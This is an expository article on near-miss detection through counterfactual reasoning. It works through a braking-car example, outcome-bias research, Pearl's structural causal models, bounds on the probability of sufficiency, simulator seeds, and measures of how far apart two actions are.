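# Near-miss detection by counterfactual reasoning: when a slightly different action would have caused serious harm

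## What a near miss is and why outcome records hide it

A near miss is an episode that ended without serious harm but would have ended in serious harm if something small had been different. Safety investigators in factories, hospitals and aviation study near misses because they expose hazards before anyone gets hurt. Near-miss detection by counterfactual reasoning means finding these episodes in a record by working out what would have happened in each one if someone had acted slightly differently. A human investigator can do this, as can software reviewing its own actions.

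A definition common in US workplaces is attributed to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator. In the version in Mississippi State University Extension's *Dawg Tracks Safety Talk*, a near miss is an incident that damaged no property and injured nobody, but where "a slight shift in time or position" could easily have led to damage or injury. OSHA itself uses looser wording on its guidance page *Incident Investigation*, where it asks employers to investigate close calls in which a worker "might have been hurt if the circumstances had been slightly different".

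Both wordings combine a claim about what happened with a claim about what did not. Anyone with the incident log can check that nobody was hurt, but the log can't show what would have followed from a slight shift that never took place. Two investigators can therefore agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about whether the episode was a near miss. The words "could" and "might" also cover a great many episodes, since almost any working day could have ended badly somehow. "Would have" is stricter and better suited to a detector, because whoever makes the claim has to name a particular change and a particular result.

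### A car that stops in time

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with an obstacle 30 m ahead. Braking begins after 0.8 s, by which time the car has covered 0.8 × 15 = 12 m. The car travels another 16.07 m while braking, so it stops after 28.07 m, 1.93 m short of the obstacle. The log entry is "no collision".

A second car approaches the same obstacle at 10 m/s, with the same delay and brakes. It stops just under 15 m short of it, and its log entry is also "no collision".

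Both entries are true and fully describe how the two drives ended. But each tenth of a second of delay in braking would have added 1.5 m to the first car's stopping distance, so it had about 0.13 s to spare. A glance at the mirror would have caused a crash. The second car had roughly a second and a half. These margins assume that the tyres would have gripped just as well if braking had started later, and supporting that assumption takes a causal model. A training procedure that scores drives only by outcome gives both the same score.

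### Narrow margins and lucky carelessness

In the first car's case, the danger can be measured as a distance, 1.93 m. Many episodes called near misses have no such distance. Suppose a driver reads a text message for three seconds at 15 m/s, covering 45 m without looking, and the road happens to be empty. Nothing came near the car, and the drive was harmless because nobody happened to cross during those three seconds.

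The term "near miss" covers both a narrow physical margin and a careless decision that happened not to cause harm. OSHA's "time or position" wording fits the narrow margin. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) covers the role of luck by defining near misses as events that have "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" but by chance do not. This definition depends on the probability of disaster before the outcome was known, so a car can have a near miss even with a hundred metres of empty road on every side.

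Lists for practical use often combine the two. Mississippi State University Extension puts a worker who alters protective equipment for comfort under the same heading as a scrape that might have been an amputation. The scrape is an injury, so it doesn't meet the definition printed above it. In hospitals, errors that somebody catches complicate the definition further. The US emergency-department study *Near miss events detected using the emergency department trigger tool* (2023) counted intercepted medical errors, conditions with potential for harm, and events in which staff had to step in. The definition is still unsettled enough that Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, consulted health-care staff, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries to clarify the features of a near miss in patient care.

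The distinction matters for a detector because the two cases call for different changes. With the stopping car, a slight change to the driver's action, such as braking a little later, produces a collision. With the driver who was reading, most changes to the action make the drive safer, because the action was already the bad part. To reveal the danger, the detector has to keep the action fixed and change the circumstances that were down to luck, for instance by putting a pedestrian on the road. A detector that only tries slightly worse actions will miss the careless driver, and so will one that only measures distances.

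### What a detector needs

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a driver, a nurse, a driving program or a language model that operates software. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, for example "brake as soon as you recognise an obstacle". (An organisation's written policies are better called "company rules" to avoid confusion.) An episode is one run of situations, actions and outcomes from beginning to end, such as a single approach to a single obstacle. The factual episode is the one that took place.

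Any near-miss detector therefore has four parts. The first is a record of what happened, which for the car means its speed, its distance and the moment braking began. The second is an alternative action, such as braking after 1.0 s instead of 0.8 s. The third is an inference about what that action would have led to. The car would have travelled 3 m further before braking, and because it had only 1.93 m to spare, it would have hit the obstacle. The fourth is a grade of harm, because hitting a cyclist is much worse than touching a cardboard box, though both are collisions.

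Near-miss detection needs a record of the situation, a plausible alternative action and a grade of harm, and each can fail while the others work. A record that omits the wet road makes the inference unreliable. If the alternative can be as extreme as steering into oncoming traffic, every drive counts as a near miss. A detector that doesn't grade harm will list the one case where someone would have died among many scraped bumpers, with nothing to distinguish it. An ordinary outcome log contains only part of the record, and no alternative actions or grades of harm.

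### Why accidents alone teach too little

The argument for detecting near misses is mostly statistical. Suppose a fleet of cars completes 1,000 trips without a collision. If the true probability of a collision on any trip is p, the chance of no collisions is (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% for every p up to about 0.003. The record is therefore compatible with a collision roughly every 330 trips, which would be far too many. If the fleet learns only from accidents, it has to keep driving until some happen.

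Near misses happen more often than accidents. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) puts them at 7 to 100 times the frequency of adverse events, meaning cases in which the care itself harmed the patient. If collisions happen once in 10,000 trips and near misses fifty times as often, a thousand trips will contain five near misses on average and very probably no collision. The Texas Department of Insurance, a state agency, repeats a higher figure of about 300 near misses for every serious injury or death, citing only unspecified "research". That figure deserves little weight, if only because any such ratio depends on what counts as a near miss.

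Having more events to study helps only if they carry information about the accidents, and there is some evidence that they do. In the emergency-department study, near misses occurred in 22.7% of the sample (19.3% when projected to the whole patient population) and were associated with a higher risk of an adverse event. Severity of illness could partly explain this association, because very sick patients stay longer and undergo more procedures, so they have more opportunities for both. Also, 77% of the events involved patient care, such as delays from crowding, and these are closer to standing hazards than to narrow escapes.

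Organisations mostly do not collect near-miss reports. The Institute of Medicine found that reporting systems for near misses were much less common than systems for adverse events. Lean Blog's *Outcome Bias, Near Misses, and Two Vials of Vecuronium* (2026) describes a nurse in a busy emergency department in the early 2000s who reached for vancomycin, an antibiotic, and began to prepare vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including the ones used for breathing. She stopped because something seemed off, but twenty years later she still could not name what it was. The post argues that leaders who see only the errors that reach a patient blame the individual and never hear of the other nurses who met the same hazard and caught it in time. This is one anecdote on a personal blog, but it shows how an outcome record can be empty even when a different action would probably have been fatal.

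### How people read a near miss

A narrow escape often makes people less cautious. A hazard usually injures nobody, and the University of Washington's course text *OSHA 7505 Introduction to Incident (Accident) Investigation* points out that this steadily encourages managers and workers to leave it uncorrected.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person deciding knew and risked. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and so feel safer. In their experiments, people rated managers whose decisions had ended in a near miss as highly as managers whose decisions had succeeded, and above those who had failed. They distinguish felt risk from calculated statistical risk, and a lucky outcome lowers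 the felt risk. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that information about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's perception of a hazard, and people who perceive little risk are unlikely to prepare for it.

In the 2012 paper, Tinsley and colleagues tested when the effect reverses, using three settings: households deciding whether to evacuate ahead of a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw the earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier choices, such as declining to take precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and led to more precautions. The pattern held in all three settings and among participants with different levels of real expertise in such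 hazards.

The researchers call the reassuring interpretation of a near miss "resilient" and the alarming one "vulnerable". People can usually interpret the same event either way. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. A resident may take this as proof that the threat is serious or as proof that it can be ignored.

The benefit of the vulnerable reading is less clear than the 2012 abstract suggests. In *Interpreting Near Misses*, a review of this research for safety professionals, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) reports that people take substantially fewer precautions after a resilient near miss, while those who hear about a vulnerable one are only about as careful as people who have heard of no near miss at all. This is consistent with the abstract if "more" precautions means more than after a resilient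 near miss, which is also the comparison Dillon draws. On that reading, telling people how close the event came to harm offsets the drop in precautions caused by the lucky outcome, but one should not count on it to make them much more careful than they would have been without the near miss.

People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* developed a ten-item questionnaire from the answers of 298 online respondents, and a person's score predicted their response to an imagined near-miss disaster. Interpretation also affects which near misses are recorded. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung and colleagues (2021) found that radiation oncology staff did not equally process and report near misses that varied in how close they had come to harm. Voluntary reports are therefore selected by the same judgement that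 a detector is supposed to correct.

*On near misses and completed tasks* (2012) reports that people had more thoughts about how things could have gone worse when they recalled the relief of narrowly escaping something than when they recalled the relief of finishing an unpleasant task. So people do imagine worse outcomes without prompting. But they had noticed these escapes and remembered them as escapes, so the finding doesn't cover a driver who looks up from a message to an empty road and has no such memory.

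Some of the reassurance people take from near misses is reasonable, and Sandman makes the best case for this. Let q be the chance that a certain kind of event, such as a tank almost exploding, ends in a real explosion. A safety professional believes that q is known and not negligible. If q is 1 in 50, a rise from five such events a year to ten doubles the expected number of explosions from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. The workers don't know q, so they are right to treat each event that ends harmlessly as evidence that q is small. Someone who starts with all values of q equally likely and sees n events with no explosion should estimate q at 1/(n + 2), which is a third after one event and about 1% after a hundred.

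This does not fully explain the experimental results. Dillon reports that people weigh the same facts about cost and calculated risk differently depending on the near misses that came before, and she suspects that near misses change their sense of danger rather than their estimate of likelihood. If people were learning sensibly about q, their likelihood estimates would have changed. But Sandman's argument still holds for records. A hundred near-explosions and no explosion is what one would see with an excellent relief valve, but one could also see it with no valve if an operator happened to be walking past each time. To find out which, someone has to examine the individual episodes and ask what would have happened if the operator had been elsewhere.

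## Why the question needs a causal model

The car that stopped 1.93 m short of the obstacle had about 0.13 s to spare, assuming its tyres would have gripped just as well if the driver had braked a moment later. This assumption can't be checked against the log, because the driver didn't brake later. Supporting it requires knowing how the delay, the road surface and the stopping distance depend on one another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a framework for writing down such knowledge.

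### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. An association question is about how likely an outcome y is when we observe x. The answer is the conditional probability P(y | x), the share of cases with x that also have y. An intervention question is about what will happen if somebody sets x from outside, regardless of what usually causes x, and Pearl writes the answer as P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual question is about what the outcome of a past episode would have been under a different x, given what actually happened. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2024) illustrates the last two with a driver. Whether braking hard will prevent an accident is an intervention question, and whether the hard braking prevented the accident is a counterfactual one.

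Answers about the same situation can differ greatly between levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example of a drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

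If every patient got the drug, 25% would survive, and if none did, 40% would. Yet the drug looks effective in the hospital's records, where 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones. Among the untreated patients who survived, 89% would have died if a doctor had prescribed the drug, though their files contain nothing alarming. That is higher than the 75% who would die if everybody got the drug, because doctors had already given it to most of the resistant patients, leaving few in the untreated group. Near-miss detection requires the figure for untreated survivors, which neither the hospital records nor the effect of treating everybody provides.

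Records of software agents can mislead in the same way. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained in a T-shaped maze where the floor was sand whenever the reward was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right. With the reward on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, because the agent had learned to follow the floor.

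### What a structural causal model contains

An analyst can compute the answers at all three levels from a structural causal model (SCM). Bareinboim and colleagues define it as four things taken together, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is the set of chance factors, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is the set of variables that the model explains.
- F contains one equation for each variable in V, of the form v ← f(pa, u), which computes the variable from its direct causes pa and its chance factors u.
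- P(U) is a probability distribution over the chance factors.

They also assume that no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. Once the chance factors U have values, the equations therefore determine every other variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from U.

For the car, the explained variables are the delay T before braking, the stopping distance S and the collision C. One chance factor, U_T, covers whatever made the driver quick or slow. The other is the deceleration G that the road allows, which is 7 m/s² on a dry road (probability 0.9) and 4.5 m/s² on a wet one (probability 0.1). The equations are:

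```
T ← U_T
S ← 15·T + 15² / (2·G)
C ← 1 if S > 30, otherwise 0
```

To answer an association question, the analyst runs the equations for every setting of the chance factors and adds up the probabilities of the settings that produce the event. For an intervention such as do(T = 1.0), the analyst replaces the equation for T with T ← 1.0 and runs the equations again with the same P(u). A counterfactual also uses the altered equations, but it replaces P(u) with P(u | e), where e is everything observed in the episode. An SCM can therefore represent "this very episode, but with a different action" by keeping the episode's chance factors and changing one equation.

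Pearl (2019) stresses in *Sufficient Causes* that this last step requires both the equations and the distribution of the chance factors. A diagram of arrows with a probability table for each variable is enough to predict the effects of actions, but it doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular past case.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the chance factors from what happened. The second, action, is to replace the equation for the variable being changed. The third, prediction, is to run the altered equations with the inferred chance factors.

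In the car's episode, the driver braked after 0.8 s and the car stopped before the obstacle. The car travelled 12 m before braking, and braking from 15 m/s takes 225/14 = 16.07 m on a dry road and 225/9 = 25 m on a wet one. On a wet road, the car would have needed 37 m in total and would have hit the obstacle. It didn't, so the road was dry, and abduction raises the probability of a dry road from 0.9 to 1.

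The action step replaces the equation for the delay with T ← 0.9 (in seconds) and leaves the other equations and the dry road unchanged. Prediction then gives a stopping distance of 13.5 + 16.07 = 29.57 m, so the car would still have stopped 0.43 m short of the obstacle. With T ← 1.0, the car covers 15 m before braking and has only 15 m left. It reaches the obstacle at speed v, where v² = 15² − 2 × 7 × 15 = 15, so v is 3.9 m/s, or about 14 km/h.

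| Braking begins after | On a dry road | On a wet road | Chance of collision, forecast beforehand | Verdict on this episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s (as happened) | stops 1.93 m short | hits at 7.9 m/s | 10% | stopped |
| 0.9 s | stops 0.43 m short | hits at 8.7 m/s | 10% | would have stopped |
| 1.0 s | hits at 3.9 m/s | hits at 9.5 m/s | 100% | would have hit at 3.9 m/s |

For a delay of 0.9 s, the forecast and the verdict differ. Someone who didn't yet know the state of the road would correctly give a 10% chance of collision. A detector that re-ran the drive many times, drawing the state of the road at random each time, would also report 10%, although all its collisions would be on wet roads and this road was dry. The driver was lucky that the road was dry, but to examine that luck, a reviewer has to change the road and keep the delay, as with the driver who was reading a message.

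How much abduction can infer depends on the recorded data. The second car, at 10 m/s, would have stopped before the obstacle on either surface, so a record of only "no collision" leaves the chance of a wet road at 10%. If the driver had braked 1.2 s later, the car would have stopped safely after 27.1 m on a dry road, but on a wet road it would have needed 31.1 m and hit the obstacle. Given that record, the chance that braking later would have caused a crash is therefore 10%. If the log also included the actual stopping distance of 15.1 m, we could infer that the road was dry and that braking later would not have caused a crash.

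Pearl's own example has the same feature, and a small slip in it shows how easy this is to get wrong. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and in one version two independent fair coins decide whether each is present. Pearl says that if there was no fire, the probability that striking a match would have started one is 1/3, which is the probability of oxygen given only that there was no fire. But his definition also conditions on nobody having struck a match. Without a lit match there would be no fire whether or not there was oxygen, so the absence of fire is no evidence about the oxygen, and its probability is 1/2. In another variant, the oxygen coin always lands the same way as the match coin. An experimenter who strikes matches at random times will get a fire half the time, but whenever nobody struck a match there was no oxygen either, so striking one would have done nothing.

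Abduction also assumes that the chance factors would have kept their values under the other action. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) discuss a similar assumption, that the factors stay constant between observing a case and acting on it. They consider it well justified for physical devices and reasonable for patients' genetic traits, but weaker for economies, where outside influences change quickly. A dry road stays dry for another 0.2 s, but a pedestrian who watches the car before stepping out may decide differently if the car approaches differently, so the model needs a separate equation for that decision.

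### Why experiments do not suffice

The car is an easy case because the equations are known from mechanics. Suppose instead that nobody knows the equations but anyone can run as many experiments as they like. A warehouse robot can take the left or the right corridor. Its operators choose the corridor by coin toss in several thousand runs and find that the robot crashes in half the runs in each corridor.

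In one warehouse that fits this result, leaked oil covers the floor of both corridors on half the days, and on those days the robot crashes whichever way it goes. In another, a trolley blocks exactly one corridor each day, the left as often as the right, and the robot crashes if it picks that one.

| Warehouse and day | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Oil leak: clean floor (half the days) | safe | safe |
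| Oil leak: oily floor (half the days) | crash | crash |
| Trolley: on the right (half the days) | safe | crash |
| Trolley: on the left (half the days) | crash | safe |

Today the robot went left and arrived safely. If the warehouse has the oil leak, the right corridor would also have been safe, so this was not a near miss. If it has the trolley, the robot would certainly have crashed in the right corridor. Each experimental run shows one cell of the table but not the one beside it, so the operators learn that half of each column is crashes but not how the outcomes in the two corridors are related. More runs would only measure the 50% more precisely. A warehouse with the oil leak on some days and the trolley on others would also fit the data, so the probability that today was a near miss could be anything from 0 to 1.

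Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for a patient who took a treatment and died. In one of their models the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would certainly have survived without the treatment, but no trial can distinguish the two models. In Pearl's version, a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. Neither guess affects the average winnings, but every winner can truthfully say "Had I acted differently I would have lost". According to Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), experiments can't settle such questions because nobody can take people who have already had a drug and re-run the experiment on them without it.

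These examples are typical. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, someone with complete and error-free answers to every question at one level still can't answer some questions at the next level up. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

But experiments do settle the counterfactuals when one variable copies another, like a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on. More generally, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that any fully deterministic finite SCM is an exception. Engineers don't draw their systems at random, and a program without random inputs is such an exception by design. The theorem also doesn't rule out experiments answering, or nearly answering, particular counterfactual questions in systems with plenty of randomness.

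Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent only partly avoids the problem by learning from its own trial and error. Their example is a player who passed the ball and wonders what a shot would have achieved. A player who learns from personal experience can answer this from ordinary frequencies, provided that nothing hidden from the player influenced both the choice and the result. Once the player adds "and I failed to score", the question needs a causal model even if there was no such hidden influence. A near-miss question always includes the result, because it starts from the fact that nothing bad happened. Pearl complains that most work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from numerical rewards, ignores the difference between these two kinds of question. An action that usually earns the reward would not necessarily have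 earned it on an occasion when the agent did something else.

The difference between two models can be meaningful even if no experiment can tell them apart. In the warehouse, a camera over the corridors would show either oil or a trolley, but the operators had no record of this chance factor. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some writers have doubted whether counterfactuals are meaningful at all, and this doubt has more force where no such record could exist. Tian and Pearl name quantum mechanics as the clearest case in which fixed chance factors are no longer a good approximation.

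### The probability of sufficiency

Pearl's framework already has a name for the number that a near-miss detector needs. Let a be the action taken, b the alternative, H = 1 serious harm, and H(b) the harm that would have followed b. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(H(b) = 1 | A = a, H = 0),

the probability that b would have caused harm, given that somebody did a and no harm came of it. Tian and Pearl explain it with epidemiology, as the probability that a healthy person who avoided some exposure would have fallen ill with it. After an accident an investigator asks the mirror question, whether the harm would have been absent under another action, and Pearl calls the answer the probability of necessity. For PS to be the probability of a near miss, b also has to be a small departure from a, which needs a measure of its own.

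Suppose again that a coin decides between the actions, and that harm follows a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.4. Take 1,000 episodes in which the agent did a, of which about 100 ended in harm and 900 did not. Because a coin made the choice, these episodes are no different on average from the ones in which the agent did b, so about 400 of the 1,000 would have ended in harm under b. But we don't know how many of those 400 are among the 900 harmless ones. If b would also have led to harm in all 100 bad episodes, 300 are left, and 300/900 = 0.333. If b would have avoided harm in all 100, then all 400 are among the harmless episodes, and 400/900 = 0.444. So the probability that b would have caused harm in a harmless episode is between about 0.333 and 0.444, and the experiment can't narrow that range.

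In general, let p be the probability of harm under a and q the probability under b, and let d be the share of episodes that end in harm either way. The share that is harmless under a and harmful under b is then q − d. Since d can't exceed p or q, and can't be less than 0 or p + q − 1,

max(0, q − p) / (1 − p) ≤ PS ≤ min(q, 1 − p) / (1 − p).

Tian and Pearl obtained these bounds by linear programming, which here searches every way of dividing the episodes into these types that is consistent with the data. The bounds are sharp, meaning they cannot be narrowed without adding an assumption. For the warehouse, where p = q = 0.5, they run from 0 to 1.

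The distance between the bounds is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, divided by 1 − p. The bounds are therefore tight whenever the action taken rarely leads to harm, which is true of most policies that anyone would deploy. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.05, PS lies between 4.9% and 5.0%, so the experiment determines it closely enough for practical purposes. But PS is a rate over all harmless episodes, so it shows that about 500 of every 10,000 were near misses without identifying which ones.

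### Records and assumptions that narrow the range

Recording the conditions of each episode helps identify the near misses and often narrows the bounds as well. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from such measurements. In the case with harm at 0.1 and 0.4, for example, the episodes might be drives for which someone recorded the state of the road. On dry roads, which make up 80% of the drives, action a never leads to harm and action b does so a quarter of the time. On wet roads, action a leads to harm half the time and action b always does. These figures still average to 0.1 and 0.4, but the bounds now meet at 0.25 for the dry drives and at 1 for the wet drives, so the overall figure is exactly one third. The reviewer also learns that every harmless wet drive was a near miss. With real data the bounds would seldom meet, but recorded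 conditions can still narrow them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowing only part of the causal diagram can also narrow the bounds.

Assuming monotonicity also narrows the range. Here it means that b never prevents a harm that a would have caused. All 100 of the bad episodes would then have been bad under b as well, and PS takes the lower value, (q − p)/(1 − p) = 0.333. Monotonicity is safe to assume with a stationary obstacle ahead and nothing else on the road, because braking later can't shorten the stopping distance. It can fail in traffic, where a driver who brakes later may avoid a collision from behind. If harm under a were instead independent of harm under b, PS would be q, or 0.4, the same as an ordinary forecast. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators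 that rely on either monotonicity or a conditional-independence assumption, and notes that both may fail in practice.

The car example shows how much these additions can help. The probability of collision is 10% for a delay of either 0.8 s or 0.9 s, so an experimenter who knew only these two figures could conclude only that PS lies between 0 and 11%. Either monotonicity or the braking equations would narrow that range to 0. The equations also give the 0.43 m, which cannot be found in a table of collision rates.

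All of this assumes that the action was chosen at random. Drivers, doctors and trained agents choose for reasons, and those reasons may be connected with the danger. Tian and Pearl work through an invented case in which a randomised trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 people on a drug and 14 per 1,000 off it, while among people who chose for themselves, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users died. Mr B chose not to take the drug and survived. The death rate on the drug was 1.6% in the trial and 0.2% among people who chose to take it, but neither figure is the chance that the drug would have killed him, because neither is specific to people who chose to abstain and then lived. Taken alone, neither set of data limits that chance at all. Together they place it between 0.2% and 3.1%, and assuming monotonicity narrows it to 0.2%. The combined data also allow a partial check on monotonicity,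 which requires the overall death rate among people who choose for themselves, 1.5% here, to lie between the trial's two rates. It does, though that alone doesn't prove the assumption.

### Whether a good simulator makes the framework unnecessary

An engineer with a good driving simulator may object that this theory is unnecessary, because they can load the recorded scene, brake 0.2 s later, and see whether the car hits anything. This works well for the car on an empty road, and Bareinboim and colleagues agree that anyone who has the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can get any causal answer by simulating them.

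A simulator whose chance factors the user can control is itself a structural causal model (SCM). Déletang and colleagues set theirs up this way, writing each new state of the agent and its surroundings as a function of the previous state and a random seed, the number from which a program generates all its chance events. With the seed fixed, every run is deterministic. The user can make a forecast by changing the seed at the start, which produces a fresh episode. To answer a counterfactual question, the user keeps the seed and changes the state at some step, producing a branch with the same history up to that step and the same random draws as the original.

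The user still has to carry out abduction. Loading the recorded scene sets the road to dry only if somebody has already worked out that it was dry. A simple method is to run the factual episode with many seeds, keep the seeds that reproduce the record, and re-run only those with the alternative action. For the car, about 900 seeds in 1,000 would pass, all with a dry road. With a record of a hundred detailed measurements, hardly any seed would pass, and the user would need an approximation.

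The result also depends on how the program uses its random numbers. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, points out that you need to know how a game uses its random elements to tell whether a changed run gets "the same" die roll. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from a single sequence and the later braking triggers one extra draw, every draw after that shifts by one place. A pedestrian may then appear for reasons unrelated to the braking. Giving each random factor its own sequence prevents this.

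Even with these precautions, matching the observed crash rates isn't enough to settle what counts as a near miss. A programmer could simulate the warehouse by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and crashing the robot if it is below 0.5, whichever corridor it takes. Another could crash it in the left corridor if the number is below 0.5 and in the right corridor otherwise. Both programs reproduce the experimental crash rates, but with the draw held fixed they give opposite near-miss verdicts, just as the oil and the trolley did. Programmers face the same kind of choice when a chance event has more than two possible outcomes, and the Gumbel-max model used in reinforcement learning is one way of making it. People can trust a simulator's verdict on late braking because engineers have tested the physics of tyres and brakes separately. If a simulator only matches the observed frequency of crashes,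 its near-miss verdicts depend on the programmer's arbitrary choice of how to code the chance event.

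## Which change to consider and what to hold fixed

The first car would still have stopped in time with another 0.1 s of delay, but it would have hit the obstacle with another 0.2 s. Whether the drive counts as a near miss therefore depends on which delay the detector tests. A causal model computes the effects of a change, but someone has to choose the change and what to hold fixed.

### Three measures of sensitivity

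The margin is the size of the smallest change that would have led to serious harm. Let d(a, b) be the distance between the action taken, a, and an alternative, b, and let H(b) = 1 mean that b would have caused serious harm in this episode. Then

margin = the smallest d(a, b) for which H(b) = 1.

On a dry road, the first car needs 16.07 m for braking. That leaves 13.93 m for the delay before braking, which the car covers in 0.929 s. The driver took 0.8 s, so the margin is 0.129 s. The second car's margin is 1.49 s. Researchers who study recorded driving use a related measure, the counterfactual safety margin.

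How worrying 0.129 s is depends on how much this driver's reactions vary. The near-miss probability allows for that by weighting each alternative by the chance that the agent would have taken it:

near-miss probability = Σ P(b) × P(H(b) = 1 | the record of the episode).

The sum runs over all the alternatives, and for a continuous quantity such as a delay it becomes an integral. Suppose the driver's delays are normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 s and a standard deviation of 0.1 s. Harmful delays begin 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, so about 10% of this driver's delays are harmful. For a second driver with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.05 s, harmful delays begin 2.57 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.5% are harmful. Both drivers have the same margin, but the first is about twenty times as likely to crash if the same approach is repeated.

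The analyst has to estimate that spread, for instance from the driver's other approaches. If a driving program always brakes at the same moment for the same input, every alternative has probability zero, and so does the near miss. The analyst then has to let the input vary, for example by adding the distance sensor's usual error.

The local slope is how fast the outcome changes as the action changes by a tiny amount. It takes little compute, but it fails to reveal the near miss if the outcome is impact speed. Impact speed is zero for every delay up to 0.929 s, so the slope at 0.8 s is zero, as it is for the second car. Past that threshold, impact speed is √(210T − 195) m/s for a delay of T seconds, so a delay only 0.01 s past the threshold causes a collision at 1.4 m/s.

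Slopes are more useful for a quantity that shrinks on the way to harm. The first car's gap of 1.93 m shrinks by 15 m for each second of delay, so the margin is 1.93 m divided by 15 m/s, or 0.129 s. The gap doesn't shrink in proportion to speed, but the slope still gives a close estimate of the extra speed that would have caused a crash, 0.655 m/s compared with the exact 0.645 m/s. A slope is little help when a nurse picks up the wrong vial, because there is no such gap to measure.

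A second of delay and a metre per second of speed can't be compared directly, so we convert both to probabilities. The spreads in this table are invented.

| Change on the dry road | Smallest harmful change | Standard deviation for this driver | Near-miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking later | 0.129 s | 0.1 s | 10% |
| Approaching faster | 0.645 m/s | 1 m/s | 26% |
| Braking less hard | 0.75 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | 0.6% |

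For this driver, speed is the weak point. A detector that only tried later braking would have missed that.

### What people mean by "almost"

People seem to judge how close an outcome was by roughly how much the action would have had to change to produce it. In *Understanding "almost"*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016) showed 40 participants drawings of a boy throwing a ball towards a target area, sometimes with a wall in front of it. Two of the balls came to rest at the same spot. One had flown high and would have cleared the wall with a slightly harder throw. The other had rolled along the ground, and the boy would have had to throw it much harder. Participants were more likely to say that the first ball "almost reached" the target. Across eight such drawings, average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the smallest extra push that would have sent the ball into the target area, and 0.82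 with the distance left on the ground. Eight drawings are few, but the result favours measuring the change to the action over measuring the remaining distance to the target.

Expectations also affect whether people say something almost happened, and they can make human judgement differ from the near-miss probability. In another of their experiments, participants saw a darts player's practice throws and then a decisive throw that missed the centre. They were more willing to say the player "almost hit" if the practice had gone badly. Even when the decisive throw landed far from the centre, 15 of 40 leaned towards "almost" for a bad player and 5 for a good one. If the same holds for crashes, people will say "almost crashed" more readily of a careful driver than of an erratic one with the same margin, even though the near-miss probability is higher for the erratic driver. Anyone who tests a detector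 against human labels should therefore expect some disagreements that aren't detector errors.

Wording can also affect which near misses a reviewer finds. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum showed participants clips in which a white billiard ball passed a black one without touching it. Participants accepted that the black ball would have gone through a gate if the white ball had taken a slightly different path, but they tended to deny that the white ball had "almost caused" this. A reviewer who looks for what "almost caused" an accident may therefore leave out a car that missed by a few centimetres.

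### How far apart two actions are

Both the margin and any list of "slightly different" actions require a way to measure the distance between actions. For delays, forces and doses, this can be the difference between the two values, so 0.9 s is closer to 0.8 s than 1.0 s is. Distance between sequences of actions takes more thought to define, because one large change may be more or less of a departure than several small ones.

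Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, present a method that takes a failed run of a reinforcement-learning agent and looks for a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided the failure. They measure closeness in three ways. Proximity is the average size of the change per step. Sparsity is the number of steps changed. Recency makes early changes cost more than late ones, since people who imagine how an event might have gone differently tend to change something that happened shortly before it. With five steps, changing the last one would cost 1/15 and changing the first 5/15. (The printed formula omits the step number from the weight, but without it the score couldn't reach the maximum of 1 that the text gives.)

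For discrete actions, proximity becomes the share of steps that differ. It then gives the same information as sparsity, and replacing "slow down" with "speed up" counts as the same size of change as replacing it with "do nothing". Gajcin and Dusparic hope to improve on this with encoders, programs that turn each action into numbers so that similar actions get similar numbers.

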